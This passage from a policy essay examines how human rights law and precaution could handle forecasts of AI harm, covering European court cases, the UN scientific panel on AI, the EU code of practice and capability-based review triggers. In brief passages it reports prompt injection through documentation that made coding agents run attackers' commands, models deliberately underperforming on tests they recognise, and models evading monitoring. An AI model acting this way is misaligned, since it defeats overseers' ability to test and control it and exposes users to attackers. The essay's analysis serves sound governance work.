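The lack of an agreed limit is at least as serious an obstacle for a court. The European judges could compare Switzerland's targets with goals that states had already accepted. If campaigners sued a government for failing to restrict dangerous agents, the judges would have to choose both the limit and how to measure it. They would probably be reluctant, since the European Court insists that courts cannot replace the decisions of parliaments and governments.

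The European Court also gives a reason not to apply its climate ruling directly to AI. It declined to apply its older pollution cases to climate change without adapting them, because those cases each concerned an identifiable source, such as a factory, while greenhouse gases come from countless ordinary activities. AI is more like the factory in this respect, because a few companies own most of the computing capacity and a government can identify where the most powerful systems come from.

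The Court already requires states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities with an identifiable source. People can rely on this duty before an accident happens. In *Hardy and Maile v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the potential danger from gas terminals in Wales was enough for two nearby residents to invoke their right to private life, but they lost because the authorities had handled the risk properly. These older cases on dangerous activities seem a better guide to what states should require of AI developers than the climate rulings, which are more useful for showing how judges can use scientific projections.

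### Uncertainty as a reason to act, and its limits

A supporter of precaution can reply that the principle exists because forecasts are weak. If states had good models of AI risk, they could rely on ordinary regulation. In 1979 the experts could only call warming plausible, and states that waited for better evidence lost time when reducing emissions would have been easier. The European Court has long held that authorities may decide complex environmental questions without complete data on every aspect, provided they carry out appropriate studies.

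This reply justifies some measures more easily than others. Even a weak forecast can support testing an agent before use, keeping logs and publishing the results, because these measures cost fairly little and would be useful even if the worst forecasts proved wrong. A ban on general-purpose models needs far stronger evidence, because it would deprive people of translation, medical information and much else. The evidence needed also depends on who is relying on the forecast. A parliament may act on a risk it considers merely plausible, but a court that rules against a state for inaction has to show that the state ought to have known of the risk.

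The main objection to precaution is that governments could use speculative harm as an excuse to restrict rights. A government that fears its critics might block all foreign chatbots on the grounds that they could one day destabilise society, and no evidence could refute that claim. According to GICJ, Khan, the special rapporteur on freedom of expression, told the Human Rights Council in June 2026 that this freedom must remain a guiding principle in governing digital technology.

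Human rights law offers some protection against this. A state that restricts expression must have a legal basis and show that the restriction is necessary for a purpose such as national security or public order. The Human Rights Committee has interpreted this to mean that the state must identify the precise threat and its direct connection with the expression it wants to restrict. A general claim that "society might become unstable" would not be enough. A ministry that wants to stop people from using AI to speak or learn must meet this test. Precaution also requires the government to justify itself, because a ministry that wants to use AI on people must show that the system is safe. Precaution therefore conflicts with free expression less often than the objection suggests.

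The conflict is real when a private use of AI is both a form of expression and a possible danger. If a state had banned personalised political messages because of the Council of Europe's 2019 warning about manipulation, it would have restricted expression without covering the kind of AI persuasion that later proved most effective. A duty to tell people when AI is being used to persuade them would have restricted expression less and covered every method.

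Restricting access to technology can also cause foreseeable harm. In a district with one doctor for 20,000 people, a health chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice may be safer than no advice at all. A health ministry that blocks it as a precaution has to count the patients who will go without help as well as those the chatbot might have misled.

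## Ways to bring forecasts into human rights institutions

A duty to act on foreseeable harm works better when someone has the job of forecasting that harm. Human rights institutions could arrange this in four ways, and the UN, the European Union and AI companies already use parts of each.

| Design | Who forecasts | How often | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing scientific body | Independent experts | Every year, with shorter papers in between | A debate among governments |
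| Duty on companies | Developers of the most capable models | At least once a year | Safeguards for the next level of risk |
| Scheduled review | The drafters of a text, or an adviser | On dates fixed in the text | A decision to keep or change the text |
| Capability trigger | Drafters choose the ability that matters, and testers measure it | Whenever a new model appears | A rule that drafters wrote in advance |

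### The UN scientific panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI is the nearest equivalent to the IPCC, whose reports judges relied on for facts in the climate cases. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel is to produce one summary report a year, plus briefs on single subjects where needed. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff cannot join, and every member must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. Minkara notes in a summary for the UN's information centre in Washington that some members work for companies or governments.

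The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members' terms began. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, expects the next annual report to inform a meeting of governments in New York in May.

The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but waiting for it may make those decisions too late. Human rights institutions know the problem well. B-Tech could describe the harms of generative AI in detail in November 2023 because people had been using ChatGPT for a year.

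The United Nations panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It cited tests in which attackers hid instructions in documentation and other material that coding agents read. The agents ran the attackers' commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. A similar attack might work on a benefits agent, which also reads documents from strangers.

The panel also found that putting a human reviewer at every step does not necessarily improve results. The panel would instead assign people to tasks that are highly uncertain, depend on context, need ethical judgement or cannot yet be checked automatically. Three months later, the Human Rights Council still asked for human control of every decision involving AI, so publishing a finding is evidently not enough to get it into a resolution.

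The chapters on human rights cover surveillance, discrimination, manipulation and children. The panel cited an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their photographs turned into sexual deepfakes, and noted that many AI rules do not explicitly consider children. It thought most of the necessary instruments, including due diligence and impact assessments, already existed, and that the open question was how to apply them.

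The panel is less useful as a source of forecasts. It sorts AI's likely development into the short, medium and long term, but gives no years or probabilities. It places self-improving agents in the long term, for example, which could mean 2030 or 2050. Nobody will be able to score such a forecast, and drafters cannot use it to set a review date. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, so it cannot help with autonomous weapons, the subject on which human rights organisations looked furthest ahead.

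The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) is more specific about time and describes several paths for AI progress to 2030. Progress could slow or stop, for instance because data or energy run short. It could also continue at its current rate, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up research on AI. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the scenarios and forecasts draw on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

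A drafting group can test a rule against each scenario without deciding which is most likely. A rule that an official must approve every step an agent takes might remain workable if progress stopped soon, but it is already impractical for long tasks and would become more so under the other scenarios. A rule that an official must approve every irreversible step is more likely to remain workable in all of them, although under rapid acceleration the official might no longer understand the steps they were approving.

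The panel's report may matter most in court. When Guterres presented it, he said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That is close to the legal test of whether a state "knew or ought to have known" of a danger. But European judges trusted the IPCC because of its strict procedures, and the AI panel has yet to earn the same trust. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the panel has not made clear how it secures and demonstrates its independence. The US government objected to how the UN chose the members, the Inquirer reports, and refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies. Switzerland never disputed the IPCC's findings, but the United States seems likely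 to dispute the panel's.

### What Europe asks companies to estimate

A developer knows more about its next model than any outside expert. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses some of this knowledge. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary but that companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

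A company that signs the safety chapter has to divide each serious risk into levels, where this suits the risk. It defines the levels by model capabilities that testers can measure. At least one level must lie beyond its current models. The company also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a company might estimate a 20 per cent chance of reaching the next level by March and a 60 per cent chance by December.

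Other parts of the code require companies to look ahead. At least every 12 months, a company that has put a model on the market must check whether its safety framework suits the models it expects to develop over the following year. When it releases a model, it must describe its plans for developing the model further in the next six months. If it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, it must deal with that risk before proceeding. The code bases this approach partly on the precautionary principle and says companies should extrapolate current trends when they look for risks.

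The duty is more precise than any provision in the human rights texts described so far, but it has two weaknesses from a human rights point of view.

The first is secrecy. The EU's AI Office receives the full framework, while the public may see only a summary, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. It describes three levels for loss of control. At the highest level, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can evade monitoring. The descriptions of the levels contain no dates, so a special rapporteur could not learn from them when OpenAI expected to reach the highest one.

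The duty also concentrates on disasters. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An agent could wrongly stop people's housing benefit in a thousand separate cases and still fall far below this threshold. Human rights bodies could ask companies for a different estimate, such as the date by which they expect their agents to handle a whole benefit claim without an official. Companies would probably have to work that out for their sales staff anyway.

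### How far AI moves during two years of drafting

Drafters can use the UN panel's figure for software tasks, a doubling every four to seven months, to choose review dates. Growth over a drafting period is 2 raised to the number of doublings, which is the length of the period divided by the doubling time. A two-year period contains about 3.4 doublings if each takes seven months and 6 if each takes four, so growth would be roughly 11-fold to 64-fold.

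| Period | Growth if length doubles every 7 months | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | A one-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times | 3.3 to 8 hours |
| 2 years | 11 times | 64 times | 11 to 64 hours |
| 3 years | 35 times | 512 times | 35 to 512 hours |

Suppose a group starts drafting when the best agents can do tasks that take a person one hour. If the trend holds, two years later the best agents will be able to do tasks that take a person between one and a half and eight working days. The panel's chart puts the doubling time at 6.6 months until October 2024 and 4.6 months since then. Because growth is exponential, even this small difference has a large effect. Over two years, the older rate gives 12-fold growth and the newer one 37-fold.

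The measurements come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. A task's "length" is the time a human expert needs to do it, not the time the agent takes. METR's main figure is the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and no welfare office could accept an agent that gets half its claims wrong. The tasks are mostly software tasks that can be marked automatically, unlike a decision on whether a mother had a good reason to miss an appointment.

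The trend also doesn't measure what happens outside the laboratory, including how many public authorities use agents, what access they give those agents and how many people suffer harm. An agent that can do tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous. Drafters should use the arithmetic only to show how quickly a description of AI goes out of date.

### Scheduled review

Task length grows tenfold in 3.3 doublings, which take between 13 and 23 months. A body that wants to check its description of AI before each tenfold increase should do so every year, or every two years if it is willing to risk being late. That schedule is practical for a handbook or a special rapporteur's annual report. It is unrealistic for a treaty, but the parties could keep the treaty's principles unchanged and review only the guidance on applying them.

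The General Assembly's resolution allows states to review the panel and decide on its future during the session that begins in September 2027, more than a year before the members' terms end, but does not require them to. A stronger clause would name who carries out the review and list the assumptions to check. HUDERIA, for example, already has organisations repeat their assessments of an AI system. A review clause would also require the Council of Europe to check whether HUDERIA's questions still suit the systems on sale.

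A review clause also has to specify what happens if nobody does the review. Some laws expire unless parliament renews them, but this would be dangerous for human rights because a government could remove a protection by doing nothing. It would be safer to keep the text in force and publish a notice of when its assumptions were last checked, partly to embarrass those who missed the review.

Reviews on fixed dates can miss new technology. A review in October 2022 would have come a month before ChatGPT's release, and the next might have been two years away.

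### Rules that take effect at a measured capability

A capability trigger avoids this delay. Drafters agree in advance on a rule for a system that does not exist yet, and the rule takes effect when tests show that such a system exists, so nobody has to predict the date correctly. Unlike Türk's red lines, a trigger does not have to ban anything and can instead require a log, a licence or a human signature.

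The EU's AI Act already has a trigger of this kind, although it is based on the computing used in training rather than on capability. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. This is easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed the same number for new legislation but conceded that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later.

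METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of such a threshold, in which extra safeguards apply once a model can complete machine-learning projects that take an expert eight hours or more, with a 50% success rate. For instance, companies would have to monitor such a model for sabotage before letting staff use it. An agent that could complete one-hour projects would be three doublings away from the threshold, or 12 to 21 months at the panel's rates. A threshold can therefore also produce a forecast, which gives governments time to prepare.

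Whether an agent should have access to people's money depends on its safety as well as its ability. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission, proposes combining capability triggers with tests of safety. At the benefits office, such a rule might give an agent that can process a whole claim access to payments only if it exceeds its instructions in fewer than one file in 10,000. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need to run the agent on about 30,000 files without finding such a mistake. That is a lot of testing for one city, but not for a supplier with thousands of customers.

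Tests can also understate what a model can do. The UN panel warns that models may recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it, whether or not someone told them to. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. A human rights trigger should work the same way, which would again put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system.

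### A 2018 recommendation, redrafted

In November 2018 Andersen advised governments to publish an AI system's purpose and have independent experts test it, which suits single-purpose software better than a language model. With a probability range, a review date and a trigger, the recommendation might have read:

> Public authorities should publish the purpose of an AI system before buying it and have independent experts test it for that purpose. This assumes that each system does one task, but there is a 10 to 50 per cent chance that by the end of 2026 a single product will translate, summarise and write well enough for ordinary office work. Authorities should publish and test each use of a product separately, and keep a record of what staff ask it to do, once independent testers find that it can do three of these five tasks as well as an average clerk: translate a letter, summarise a file,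 answer a claimant's question, draft a decision and rank applicants. Access Now will review this recommendation by November 2020 and every two years after that.

The upper end of the range comes from the 2016 survey of AI researchers, which Andersen could have read. It put the chance of AI writing a good high-school essay by 2026 at 50 per cent. A product that writes equally well and also does other office work cannot be more likely than one that only writes, so 50 per cent is a reasonable ceiling. The lower end is a guess, because the survey had no question about one system doing many tasks.

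| Date | Event | Effect of the redraft |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | GPT-3 is six months old | The review finds that "one task" no longer describes all AI |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT appears on the last day of the month | The review probably misses it, but the trigger still applies |
| 2023 | Language models probably pass the office test | Authorities have to publish and test each use |

The 2020 review would have been the most valuable part because it would have come ten months before OHCHR's report on privacy, which did not discuss general-purpose models. That report used Kaye's definition of AI and could just as easily have used Access Now's correction.

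The trigger would have helped the city where an employee asked a language model which housing applicants were most deserving. Under the original recommendation, the city could say that it had published the model's purpose and tested the model. The redraft would have made ranking applicants a separate use that needed its own test, and the record of requests would have shown that someone had skipped that test.

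The redraft would not have bound any government, since Access Now can only make recommendations. It would not have helped Robert Williams, whom police arrested because of a single-purpose system. It also benefits from hindsight. A drafter in 2018 might well have chosen the wrong tasks for the trigger, perhaps driving a car or diagnosing cancer, and waited for years while language models spread through public offices. Setting the review date required no such foresight, since any drafter could have written "November 2020" without knowing anything about GPT-3.

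### Objections

Companies could skew their forecasts in either direction, since predicting a powerful model soon attracts investors and predicting it later postpones safeguards. A regulator could look for this by comparing what a company tells the AI Office with what it tells its shareholders. The EU's code also lets companies use forecasts they have produced together, which could correct individual mistakes or hide the fact that one company expects trouble soon. Publishing each company's forecast and later scoring its accuracy would make it riskier to skew forecasts either way.

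Competition can weaken the safeguards even if the forecast is honest. Some companies' frameworks contain clauses that let the company change its approach if a rival releases a dangerous model. In July 2026 the AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. A trigger that protects people's rights therefore belongs in law or in a public contract, where the company cannot rewrite it.

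A numerical forecast can look more precise than it is. Forecasters have a poor record on AI, and the UN panel found that estimates of AI's economic effect differ by a factor of about ten. An official may also read "20 per cent" as "it won't happen". But a wide range can still settle a practical question. For example, drafters may have to decide whether to write rules for agents that do a full day's work by themselves. If agents can now do one hour of work, the two-year forecast is 11 to 64 hours. Both ends are longer than a working day, so the drafters need the rules either way. If the two ends would lead to different decisions, drafters should say so and leave the decision to a trigger.

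Money is a more serious problem for the UN, which is in financial crisis. Even the scientific panel depends on existing UN resources and voluntary donations. But the designs differ greatly in cost. Adding a review date to a report costs almost nothing until the date arrives, and a rapporteur can read the panel's annual report for free. The UN's 2024 survey of experts took less than two weeks. Capability tests are far more expensive. The panel notes that realistic tests for agents cost more to build than knowledge quizzes, and that few organisations have invested enough in them. A human rights body should therefore rely on tests that others run and spend its own money on deciding which results should trigger a rule.

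People also need to know what the law requires of them, and a rule that depends on a test result could change overnight. A government could solve most of this problem by publishing a list of the systems that have reached the threshold and giving users three months' notice. Task length would grow by between 35 and 68 per cent in those three months at the panel's rates, which seems acceptable in exchange for certainty. Triggers are best suited to duties on authorities and companies, which can follow such a list. They are a bad basis for punishing an individual who could not have known that a chatbot had passed a test. Rules without triggers are not always clearer, as the word "significantly" in the Framework Convention shows.

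The last objection is that forecasting leaves out the people AI affects. The group of forecasters is small. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, led the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and chaired one of the working groups that wrote the EU's code, so agreement among the panel, the report and the code is weaker evidence than it appears. Epoch AI reports that many of the people who answered a 2025 survey on AI progress were early in their careers and expected rapid change. The UN panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI.

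This can make a forecast wrong as well as unfair. The 2016 survey's forecast of passable machine translation by 2024 was accurate for English and French. But for Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, the panel cites a machine translation for patients that described the intravenous antibiotics they had received as "insecticides". The forecast would have been a poor reason for a hospital to dismiss its interpreters.

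The EU's code mentions interviews with lay people and consultations with communities, but only as examples of methods a company might use. A human rights body could make them compulsory in its own work and divide the questions between AI researchers and the people affected. Researchers can estimate when an agent will be able to process a benefit claim. People who live on benefits know better which letters their welfare office is likely to stop reading once it has such an agent, whom it is likely to suspect first, and how long it is likely to take to correct a mistake.
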